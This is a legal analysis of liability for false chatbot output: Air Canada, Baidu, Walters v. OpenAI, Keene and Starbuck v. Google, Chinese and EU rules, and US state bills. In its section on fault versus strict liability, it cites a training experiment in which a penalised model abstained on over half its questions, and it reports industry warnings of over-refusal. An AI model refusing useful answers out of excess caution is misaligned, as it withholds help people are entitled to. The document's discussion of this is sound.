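Air Canada had written the bereavement policy itself, so it could have checked the chatbot's answer against the correct one before any customer saw it. The Chinese provider offered a general assistant that might be asked about any university, and the provider had no special knowledge of this one. Customers know that a chatbot company is not an authority on university campuses, whereas they can sensibly treat an airline's website as an authority on the airline's fares.

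The evidence also differed. Moffatt bought two tickets because of the answer and could show the resulting loss, whereas Liang challenged the answer almost immediately. Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken care, while the Chinese company documented its warnings and technical measures.

The two cases came out differently more because of who made the statement and what it was about than because Canadian and Chinese law differ. If Liang had believed the chatbot and missed an application deadline, he could have proved a loss but would still have lost on fault. If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's fares, the airline would not have made the statement, and he would have needed a claim against OpenAI much more like Liang's. If the Chinese chatbot had misdescribed the refund terms for its own subscriptions, the company would have found it harder to argue that it wasn't using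 the model to communicate its intentions.

### When a Chinese provider is at fault

A later Chinese case shows that the fault standard doesn't always protect providers. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found a false claim in Baidu's AI search answers that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. According to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), he sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly through Baidu's hotline and a government hotline, but the claim never completely disappeared.

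Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable and that technology should be treated as neutral. Two levels of court rejected these arguments and found Baidu at fault. Li had asked for money, including 150,000 yuan for lost work, and an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months. He got a written apology but no damages, because the courts took into account that the technology was at an early stage and that Baidu had taken some remedial steps.

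Li had a stronger case than Liang because the false answer damaged Li's reputation, which the Civil Code protects directly, and because Baidu had received complaints about that specific falsehood. A warning to users would also have helped Baidu less, since it can't protect a person's reputation with a user who believes he is a criminal. The lack of damages is the weak part of the result, because a company that pays nothing after ignoring complaints has little financial reason to answer the next one.

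On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, called Opinions. China has no dedicated AI law, so the court based them on existing statutes. The court explained the next day that, under the Opinions, liability for harm involving AI is based on fault unless a statute imposes strict liability or presumes fault. Separate articles cover defective AI products and self-driving cars, so classifying a chatbot as a service does not mean that everything containing AI is a service.

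For generated content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights, the Opinions adapt the notice rule that applies to online platforms. A provider is liable if the injured person notifies it and it doesn't promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the content. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained in a state television report that providers can't predict every prompt or review every output in advance, but they can act after a notice (*AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？*, edited by 钟 for a Hangzhou news site, 2026). A notice is much less help to someone in Moffatt's position, who learns that the answer was false only after spending the money.

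### Fault or strict liability

The strongest practical argument for strict liability is that customers can't see how a provider trains and tests its system. Under a fault standard, a claimant who has lost a few hundred dollars may need an expensive expert to show that the provider should have done more. Strict liability would remove that step and give providers a reason to keep reducing errors after they meet the industry's usual standard.

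A chatbot provider, however, answers questions on almost every subject, often for free, and one wrong answer can reach many people. If it had to pay for every resulting loss, it might refuse a large share of useful questions. This is a realistic concern, because in training experiments by Gao and colleagues, a model that lost a point for each wrong answer abstained on more than half of its questions. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou Internet Court, also warned in 浙江法治报 that strict liability at an early stage could discourage innovation.

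*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), an economics paper, separates this question from that of who should pay. It presents a mathematical model in which an expert, such as a doctor, uses AI advice to choose between a safe option and a risky one that could harm a client. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but others can't observe how much it spends. The expert, whom the paper calls the operator, can put effort into checking the advice. In the model, the law makes either the developer or the operator pay for any harm.

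Suppose a risky treatment brings a benefit of $V$ and causes harm $H$ with probability $q$. The AI system is reliable with probability $\rho$ and otherwise recommends one option at random. If checking always reveals a hallucination, and the treatment would not be worthwhile without reliable advice, then the value of a check after the system has recommended the treatment is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)/2}{\rho(1-q)+(1-\rho)/2}\,(qH-V).$$

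The fraction is the probability that the recommendation is a hallucination, and the bracket is the expected net loss that a check would prevent if it is one. Let $V$ be 100, $H$ be 1,000 and $q$ be 20%. A check is then worth about 13.5 if the system is reliable 80% of the time, and about 1.3 if it is reliable 98% of the time. If a check costs 5, the doctor should check the first system's recommendation but not the second's.

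A doctor who must pay for the harm has exactly the right incentive to check. One who doesn't pay, and doesn't care about reputation or the patient's welfare, has no reason to check either system. But if only the doctor pays, the developer has too little reason to make the system more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to check. Once the technology is accurate enough that checks are unnecessary, liability should move to the developer.

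In the model, better basic technology can make matters worse if it leads experts to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile. Making the developer pay can reduce the use of AI, because an expert who expects to check too little may avoid the system to protect their reputation. The paper also considers a compromise in which the developer is liable only if the expert supervised the AI. That gives the expert a reason to check, but a court would need reliable evidence of the supervision.

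The model supports making the airline pay in Moffatt's case, because the airline could check its chatbot against its own policy far more easily than a grieving passenger could. It fits Liang's case less well, because he used the chatbot without an expert intermediary and could check its answer on the university's website. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how doctors or companies respond to liability in practice. But its assumption that nobody outside the developer can see how much the developer invests in accuracy strengthens the case for strict liability, because a court applying a fault standard would have to assess that investment.

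### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has chosen strict liability for some of the harm that AI causes. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. In technically complex cases, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove.

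The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover property used only for professional purposes, or data used professionally. It also excludes pure economic loss, and neither an invasion of privacy nor discrimination is enough by itself for a claim. Damage to reputation is not on the list of compensable harm.

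Neither Moffatt nor Liang could therefore have used the directive, since an overpriced ticket and a missed application are both economic losses. Dora Pellwick couldn't use it to recover for a false report that she had been in prison. A patient who took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice would have a better claim, but the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, state that information is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it contained harmful health advice, in that case a column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

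The patient's lawyer would have to argue that the defect lies in the software that generated the dose and not only in the words. That argument is reasonable because the software, unlike a newspaper, calculates an answer for each user, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it. A separate proposed AI Liability Directive would have presumed fault by AI operators for a broad range of damage, according to De Chiara and colleagues. The EU withdrew it, which leaves most claims for economic loss to national law.

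### Chatbot bills in Illinois and Minnesota

American state legislators proposed three quite different solutions in 2026.

| Bill | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 5044 | Anyone who creates, distributes or offers a chatbot | Any injury the chatbot causes a user, however careful the provider was |
| Illinois SB 3368 | A business or other body that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot | Materially wrong, misleading, contradictory or harmful information that causes loss |
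| Minnesota HF 4452 | A business or other body that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot | Responses for which a person would need a medical, mental health or legal licence |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), HB 5044, comes closest to the rule that the Hangzhou court rejected. It treats chatbots as products and makes the provider liable even if it "exercised all reasonable care". Users who win could recover their actual damages and legal fees. The bill does not define "injury", so it is unclear whether it would cover Moffatt's lost money. It also protects only users, so it would not cover Pellwick if a client had asked the question. Its two main provisions are inconsistent, since one refers to ordinary product liability, which requires a defect, while the other covers any injury the chatbot causes. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) records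 that the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 27 March.

SB 3368, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), reads almost like a response to Moffatt's case. A business that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative would have to ensure that the chatbot's answers match its formal policies and terms of service. It could not escape liability by telling customers that they were talking to a machine. For financial loss, it would have 30 days after learning of the harm to correct the information and remedy the harm. Under such a law, Air Canada could have refunded Moffatt within that period and avoided the case.

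The bill exempts developers that license their technology to such a business. That gives the customer one obvious defendant, and the business can try to recover its costs from the developer by contract. The main drafting problem is that the bill forbids a business to "disclaim" liability but does not clearly state what makes the business liable. A court could read it as creating a new claim or merely as removing a defence to an existing one. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and had made no further progress by 20 June.

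The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4452* (2026) would forbid a business to let its chatbot give substantive medical, mental health or legal advice of a kind that requires a licence, even if the advice is correct. Users could sue for damages, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence. The bill would impose strict liability only for companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, and only if a business fails to make proper efforts to identify minors and a minor self-harms as a result of using the chatbot.

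HF 4452 went to the House commerce committee on 18 March, and FastDemocracy's *HF 4452* (2026) lists no action after another sponsor joined on 23 March. A Senate committee amended and postponed a related bill on 24 April, according to FastDemocracy's *SF 4997* (2026). Neither bill had reached a floor vote by late June.

On the day of the Senate hearing, the tech industry group NetChoice (2026) argued that SF 4997's vague standards and strict liability would lead companies to censor too much or withdraw useful tools. It also called the bill vulnerable under the First Amendment's protection of speech. NetChoice represents companies that would be liable, but its warning about losing useful answers is plausible for a ban on advice like the one in HF 4452. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might lose a correct explanation of an eviction deadline along with the false ones. A rule limited to inaccurate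 answers would avoid that loss, though courts would have to decide how accurate a chatbot must be.

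## Defamation and disclaimers: Walters v. OpenAI and Keene v. Google

The customers in the Canadian and Chinese cases read the false answers themselves, but a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used it. The harm comes from what other people believe, and in the United States that person would normally sue for defamation. Such suits over AI output are still rare. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, published in Reason in June 2026, the law professor Eugene Volokh counted the eighth and ninth in US courts. Both plaintiffs allege that AI systems exaggerated the accusations in real documents rather than inventing new ones.

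### What a plaintiff has to prove

A defamation plaintiff has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact that would damage the plaintiff's reputation, that at least one person other than the plaintiff received it (called "publication"), that the defendant was at fault, and that harm followed. The law presumes harm from some statements, such as a false accusation of a serious crime.

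How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Since the Supreme Court decided *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials have had to prove "actual malice", and the Court later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that the defendant acted out of spite. Recklessness requires serious doubts about the statement's truth, so failing to check a fact is not enough. People who are public figures only in connection with a particular controversy face the higher standard only for statements related to it.

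Private figures usually have to prove only negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would. They may still need to prove actual malice to win punitive damages or presumed damages, which require no proof of loss.

| Plaintiff | Fault needed for proven losses | Fault needed for presumed or punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Public figure | Actual malice | Actual malice |
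| Private figure, matter of public concern | Negligence in most states | Actual malice |
| Private figure, private matter | Negligence in most states | States may accept less than actual malice |

A US court would probably treat Dora Pellwick as a private figure if she sued over the sentence about prison. If she proved that the provider was careless, she could recover the fees from a client she had lost.

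### Whose state of mind counts

These standards assume that a person wrote or approved the statement. If a reporter falsely accuses someone of embezzlement, a court can examine what the reporter knew and which sources he checked. When a chatbot generates the accusation, nobody at the company reads it before the user does. The company knows that its model sometimes generates false statements, but not that it has generated one about this person.

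Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) that actual malice depends on what the company knows, not what the AI knows. A plaintiff therefore has to find fault in what people did, either when designing the system or after learning of the falsehood.

A claim about the system's design is more promising for a private figure, because negligence covers precautions that a company failed to take. For example, if a system cites a web page for an accusation, its developer could have had a program check that the page contains the accusation. A public figure needs evidence of something closer to deliberate indifference. Robby Starbuck, for instance, alleged that Google engineered bias into its model (Claims Journal, 2026).

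Notifying the company of a falsehood gives a public figure a more direct way to prove actual malice. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's files contained articles that would have exposed errors in an advertisement it printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove knowledge, because the plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for publishing the advertisement knew of the errors. By the same reasoning, a correct article somewhere in a model's training data does not show that the developer knew the truth. A letter from the injured person is much better evidence, and Volokh writes that a company that lets its model keep repeating the falsehood after such a letter may be acting with actual malice. The plaintiff may still have to prove that the letter reached someone who could act on it.

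A company's safeguards could also become evidence against it. If a detector flagged an accusation as probably false and the system displayed it anyway, a plaintiff could argue that the company had ignored serious doubts. That would be awkward, since a company that ran no detector would have no such record.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT said the complaint accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and that nobody had accused him of either offence. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its spokesmen. Riehl knew within 90 minutes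 that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia that June. OpenAI argued, among other things, that ChatGPT's output did not count as publication. According to a filing in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the company moved three times to dismiss the case, and the court denied the last motion in January 2024. The judge gave no reasons for the denial, including on the publication argument. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no disputed fact could change the result. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

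The first was that ChatGPT had not communicated a statement of fact to Riehl. Cason considered what a reasonable reader in his position would have understood. The law firm Quinn Emanuel identifies four facts that she emphasised:

- ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not access the document.
- OpenAI's terms of use said that output might be inaccurate.
- Riehl had a copy of the real complaint.
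- He quickly recognised the answer as an invention.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data and that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could return "flat-out fictional responses". This ground is therefore narrow. It applies much less to a prospective client who asks about Pellwick, has never seen a chatbot invent anything and has no court file to check.

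The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes hallucinate. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer could be liable for any mistake, however careful it had been. She also found that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done.

The judge in Walters was right that general knowledge of error can't be enough, since every newspaper knows it will print some mistakes. But the error rate and the cost of lowering it are relevant to negligence, and Walters gave her no evidence on either. A later plaintiff could, for example, have an expert test whether a consistency check like the one Kalai and colleagues used would have caught the false answer.

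Cason also held that Walters was a public figure and had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to prevent such errors were industry-leading, and Walters did not try to rebut him. Goldman, a law professor, points out that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry's standard and will probably always meet it. The Hangzhou court's reliance on common industry measures has the same weakness. Goldman also reads the order as implying that taking steps against hallucination always rules out actual malice. That would go too far, because a company can work hard to lower its average error rate and still ignore a letter about one specific falsehood, though Walters had not sent such a letter.

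The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had lost nothing, and he could not get punitive damages because he had not asked for a correction or retraction, as the ABA Journal reports. He could not get presumed damages either, because of that concession and because the subject was a matter of public concern, which required him to prove actual malice.

The decision comes from a state trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. Google has nonetheless made the decision's treatment of warnings part of its defence in a case about ordinary search results.

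### Keene v. Google

James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

Keene alleges that four of Google's AI Overviews made false statements about him in May and June 2025. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) lists them:

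| Search | What the Overview allegedly said about Keene |
|---|---|
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | He was serving life without parole for multiple convictions |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | He was serving life without parole for murdering three women |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | He had a conviction for drug trafficking |
| "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" | He was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina |

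Each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that, according to Keene, did not contain the statement. If so, the claims about a life sentence were both factuality errors and faithfulness errors. The system probably confused Keene with Hall, who is serving a life sentence.

Google moved to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Google* (2026), the company argued in a brief of 12 January 2026 that the disclaimers attached to AI Overviews would stop ordinary users from believing that the Overviews conveyed facts. It also described Overviews as starting points for research and said that users could easily check the linked page.

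On 14 September Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago allowed the claim to proceed on the three Overviews about a life sentence. The claim no longer covers the Overview about drug trafficking, probably because that one was close to the truth.

Durkin did not decide whether a disclaimer can defeat a defamation claim. Google said every Overview carries a warning that it "may include mistakes". Keene's complaint and exhibits showed no such warning, and he said none appeared in his lawyer's test searches. At this stage a judge has to accept the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts, so Durkin analysed the case as if there had been no disclaimer. Google can raise the argument again if it can prove that the warning was there.

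He did reject the argument about links. A user would discover the contradiction only by opening the Wikipedia page, and many would have no reason to. He reasoned that a citation makes a statement look more factual, because the reader assumes the Overview is summarising the source. This is persuasive, because the purpose of a summary is to save people from reading the page.

Durkin also distinguished *Walters* because Riehl had deliberately gone to a chatbot and received repeated signs that its answer was unreliable, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for a fact. Google had described its search engine as a way to find "relevant and reliable information". Cason considered how a reasonable person with Riehl's knowledge would understand the statement, while Durkin considered an ordinary user. The difference is justified because only Riehl received the statement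 about Walters, while anyone could have searched for Keene's net worth.

### What a disclaimer can do

Even if Google proves that its warning appeared, a general disclaimer should carry limited weight. It lets readers know that some answers are wrong, but not which ones. If 95 answers in 100 are right, a reader who has seen the warning still has good reason to believe the next answer. US law also holds people liable in many cases for repeating a rumour, even when they add that it may be untrue.

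Specific warnings deserve more weight. ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open the document, which cast doubt on that particular summary. A search engine could tell users that the linked page does not mention a prison sentence, though a system able to detect this could omit the claim instead. A disclaimer may also count as one of the precautions a reasonable company takes, but, as in the Baidu case, it does little for the person the answer describes. According to Security Management, a court in Munich granted a temporary injunction ordering Google to stop spreading false claims in its AI Overviews.

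### Keene's amended complaint

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he counts as a limited public figure and must therefore prove actual malice. His argument rests mainly on notice. He says he complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and after 27 June 2025, and that Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

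The complaint alleges that false statements continued for more than a year after that:

- On 15 June 2026 an Overview again placed him in Butner, serving life without parole.
- On 8 July an Overview called him a "successful drug/gun dealer".
- On 27 September an Overview called him a former drug-dealing "kingpin".
- On 28 September an Overview described his ten-year sentence as punishment for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy.

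Keene says that he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin.

The statement from 15 June is the strongest evidence of actual malice, because it repeated a claim that had appeared almost a year earlier and that Keene says he had reported. The apology, if he can prove it, would show that someone at Google knew the claim was false. The later statements are weaker evidence unless he had reported those errors too, because Google could have known that Keene was not serving a life sentence without knowing that he never sold guns. A court may also see "kingpin" as an exaggeration about a man who did conspire to distribute drugs.

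The complaint gives the amount claimed as at least $2.5 million in one place and "$250.000.000" in others, with no explanation for the difference. Google had not responded to the complaint when Bot Mutiny published its report on 15 October.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a better claim because it appears to be a private figure, so negligence may be enough, and because it alleges specific losses. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had found claims through Google that the state attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices and that it had settled, though no government had ever sued it.

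The company sued in state court in March 2025. As in Keene's case, it alleges that the AI Overview cited several sources, none of which contained the accusation. It also alleges that a customer raised the accusation on 5 March and cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive said it was false.

Wolf River claims far more in total. It put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The 2024 figure alone equals the full price of about 165 contracts of that size, and the lost profit on each contract would be less than its price. Wolf River will have to show how many customers left because of the Overview rather than for other reasons.

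So far the reported rulings in *Keene v. Google* concern only which court should hear the case, not whether Google defamed the company. Google tried to move the case to federal court on 9 June 2025, 87 days after receiving a letter that stated the $24.7 million figure. The limit was 30 days, so Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to state court in January 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains.

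### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. The immunity does not cover a service's own content, and the statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it.

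AI companies can reasonably argue that Section 230 protects them. Other people wrote the text a model learns from, users write the prompts, and an AI Overview summarises other people's web pages. Courts have also protected automated search results that gave a false impression. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google preview placed the words "indecency with a child" next to the name of a man who had never faced such a charge, because two unrelated cases appeared one after the other in a legal document. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google.

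The preview in *O'Kroley*, however, consisted of words copied from the document. If no page reports that Keene is serving a life sentence, no other person provided that information, and Google's system composed it. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the immunity would not cover content an AI system generates itself. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh and Jane Bambauer also believe that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) discusses *Bouck*, a ruling under which generative tools can make a platform a creator of content. OpenAI won *Walters* on other grounds, so it did not settle the question.

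The better view is that immunity depends on where the falsehood came from. The argument for immunity is weak for an accidental hallucination and much stronger for a planted falsehood that the system quotes accurately. If someone posts a fake news report about Pellwick and a chatbot reproduces it with a link, another person provided the information. A summary that turns "a blog accuses her of fraud" into "she committed fraud" falls in between, because the blog made the accusation but the system added the certainty. The same question could arise in the newer suits over exaggerated summaries.

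### A duty to block after notice

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh proposed that once someone tells a company about a specific false and damaging statement its model has made, the company should have to take reasonable steps to stop the model from repeating it. The company would not have to check every sentence the model might produce. If it knowingly did nothing after being told, a public figure could use that to prove actual malice. China's Supreme People's Court adopted a similar notice rule in 2026, whereas Volokh would reach his result by applying existing US libel law.

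The proposal solves the problem of locating fault, because a person at the company can read the notice and compare it with the evidence. This may also be easy, as in Keene's case, where someone could have checked by opening one Wikipedia page.

One objection is that people will send false notices. A man with a real fraud conviction could deny it, and a cautious company might suppress the truth to avoid a lawsuit. An appeals court gave this reason in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), when it held that Section 230 protects online services even after they receive notice of a defamatory post. The objection is weaker for generated text. A social network usually can't tell whether a user's story about a neighbour is true, but an AI company can at least check whether its system had any source for the accusation. Even after sending a notice, the plaintiff would still have to prove in court that the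 statement was false.

Blocking is technically difficult as well. A filter for one sentence will miss paraphrases. Filtering a name instead blocks true information too, and affects everyone who shares the name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. A more precise method would use a second model to check whether an answer repeats the reported accusation in any wording.

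No such check will catch every false answer. Suppose users ask about Pellwick 200 times a month and the chatbot calls her a convicted fraudster in 10% of its answers. A filter that catches 95% of those answers reduces them from 20 a month to one. A company that installed the filter and kept improving it would not be reckless, even though it knew that an occasional false answer might get through. The company would be much harder to defend if it sent an apology and changed nothing.

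Like the Chinese rule, the proposal does little about harm that comes before the notice. Chatbot conversations are private, so Pellwick may not know about the accusation until a client has left. To recover the lost fees, she would have to prove that the provider was negligent before it heard from her.

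## Starbuck v. Google: who caused the false statements

James Keene's case depends mainly on errors that Google allegedly failed to fix after he complained. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, makes a similar claim but also alleges that Google designed its AI to damage his reputation. Google replies that Starbuck deliberately provoked the false answers. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge let Starbuck's case go ahead without deciding who was right.

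### The earlier case against Meta

Starbuck campaigns against companies' diversity programmes. In August 2024, while he was criticising Harley-Davidson, one of its dealers posted a screenshot of false claims that Meta's chatbot had made about him, according to Fortune. He sued Meta in 2025, partly over a claim that he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, as techyes reports. Public's *Robby Starbuck* notes that in this dispute too he blamed human programming rather than hallucination. Because the case settled, no court examined why the chatbot had produced the claims.

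The dealer's screenshot was useful evidence because it showed that someone other than Starbuck had seen the answer and used it against him. He has less evidence of that kind against Google.

### From Bard to the 22 answers

Starbuck's *Complaint* and the judge's opinion give this sequence of events:

| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Starbuck posts on X that Google's chatbot Bard has falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacts him the same day |
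| 8 February 2024 | Google merges Bard into Gemini |
| 22 February 2024 | Starbuck posts again, and a senior director in Google's AI divisions starts following his account |
| 24 February 2024 | The employee writes that she tried to help without success and has resigned |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | Starbuck's lawyers send Google two letters, which its legal department receives |
| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's systems produce the 22 answers listed in the lawsuit |
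| 22 October 2025 | Starbuck sues for more than $15 million |

Most of the 22 answers accuse Starbuck of sexual misconduct, abuse or other crimes. Four place him at the Capitol riot. Google does not contend that any of the 22 answers are true. According to the complaint, the systems supported their accusations with invented articles, some attributed to real journalists.

All 22 answers at issue date from 2025, fifteen of them from 14 to 21 August. The complaint attributes these fifteen to Gemma, a family of models that developers can download, and most of the later ones to Gemini. On the day Starbuck sued, a Google spokesman said that his claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard that the company had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Some of the history in the complaint fits that description, but none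 of the answers at issue are that old.

### Did Starbuck induce the answers?

Google asked the court to dismiss the case in November 2025. It argued that Starbuck caused the statements by misusing developer tools to induce hallucinations, according to Particle.news' *Google Moves to Dismiss Robby Starbuck Defamation Suit Over AI Outputs*. It also objected that he had not disclosed his prompts. A commentary hostile to Google in Mind Matters (2025) quotes the company's argument that if Starbuck had "elicited" the answers, this would "foreclose any claim for defamation". The argument makes sense for answers that only Starbuck received, because a false statement can't damage his reputation if no one else sees it.

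The complaint gives Google some support for arguing that Starbuck induced the false statements. Someone kept dated records of the answers, starting two days after the second letter, so Starbuck or people helping him were probably testing the systems. One question was how many victims he had, which assumes that there were some. But Gemma had already generated accusations against him that day, so this question may have prolonged a falsehood that began without it. Repeating a question after a complaint is also a sensible way to check whether a company has fixed the problem.

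Two incidents are harder for Google to blame on Starbuck. A woman told him that a member of her mothers' group had found a "biography" by Google's AI containing assault allegations. Something a stranger read on Google AI led him to believe that Starbuck had been at the Capitol riot. If these accounts are accurate, people with no apparent interest in provoking an error received false answers, and the defence that Starbuck induced the false statements would cover only some of them.

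### What the Delaware court had to decide

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion in full. At this stage, a Delaware judge asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win if his factual allegations are true. The test is stricter in the federal court hearing *Keene*, where the claim must be plausible. The Hoover Institution calls Delaware's rules "unusually permissive" in its description of a discussion between Volokh and Bambauer, recorded six days after the ruling.

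Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question. She expressly took no position on whether Starbuck's claims were viable. Later courts can cite the opinion for what a complaint must contain, but it offers little guidance on what a plaintiff must prove about an AI system at trial.

### Who received the answers

Starbuck's complaint mentions his children, his colleagues, the two people who approached him, and 2,843,917 users. Adams held that Starbuck didn't have to name the two people yet. He also didn't have to show that anyone believed the accusations, because in Delaware it is enough that a recipient would understand them as defamatory.

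The figure of 2,843,917 came from Gemini. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the chatbot about its users while arguing that it constantly invented facts about him. Adams replied that it was at least possible that Google's AI tracked its users, counted them correctly, and gave the number without improper manipulation. She called the figure "the necessary link" between the 22 answers and people who could have read them.

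That gives the figure more weight than it deserves. The complaint appears to date Gemini's statement to 9 September 2025, but four of the 22 answers came later, so the figure can't include the people who received them. The figure is also surprisingly high. Google had reported more than 400 million monthly users for the Gemini app, so about one in 140 would have received falsehoods about a single activist, though the figure may cover a longer period and other Google products.

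Without the figure, Starbuck may have to prove separately that someone else read each answer. The case could then cover only the accusations that his family, colleagues and two witnesses saw. At the hearing, his lawyer acknowledged that the two witnesses would have to give their names and testify, and that this was probably "our problem at that stage".

Google also argued that its warnings about accuracy meant no reasonable reader could rely on the answers. Adams left the warnings for a later stage, as the judge in *Keene* would also do. Starbuck's complaint did not mention them, and Adams had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them.

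### The three arguments for actual malice

Both sides agreed, for this motion, to treat Starbuck as a public figure, so he has to prove that the people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. Adams rejected Google's argument that Starbuck already needed to show this by "clear and convincing" evidence, because that standard applies only to proof. She let him rely on three kinds of allegation.

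The first is an answer Gemini generated in September 2025, which attributed its falsehoods not simply to a "hallucination" but to "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagreed politically. Before seeing any evidence, Adams would not rule out that Google's AI "can review and understand its own programming and design" and that its answer was true. If the answer was true, she wrote, Google would have acted deliberately, not just recklessly. She called the theory "sensational", a word Calvert (2026) also highlights in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

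The second piece of evidence is Starbuck's posts on X. They were about different falsehoods, which Bard had produced, but Adams kept them in the case because Google had combined Bard with Gemini and the two might share a design. The posts are weak evidence because a complaint about one falsehood doesn't alert anyone to a different one two years later.

The letters from Starbuck's lawyers are much better evidence, although neither side gave them to the court. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who might then have done nothing. Both letters predate all 22 answers, so they can only have reported the same accusations in earlier answers. Google objected that the letters went to its legal department, not its engineers. Adams would not assume that Google's lawyers had no responsibility for policing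 the output, since managing such a system is "certainly a team effort".

Even if the letters did report those accusations, a company is hardly reckless for failing to correct a model within two days, the time between the second letter and the first listed answer. The last answer came 66 days after that letter, which is harder to excuse, but that answer accused Starbuck of a shooting, which the letters may not have mentioned. The riot accusation appeared on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August. If the letters mentioned it, the repetition on 27 August is good evidence that Google had not fixed a known error.

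Adams added that invented sources can support a finding of actual malice, a point neither side had directly argued. That inference is weak for a language model, which can generate a fake article without anyone at the company knowing.

Google relied on *Walters* here too, but Adams distinguished it because the judge in that case had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Mark Walters had also produced no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer about him would probably be false, whereas Starbuck says he warned Google in advance.

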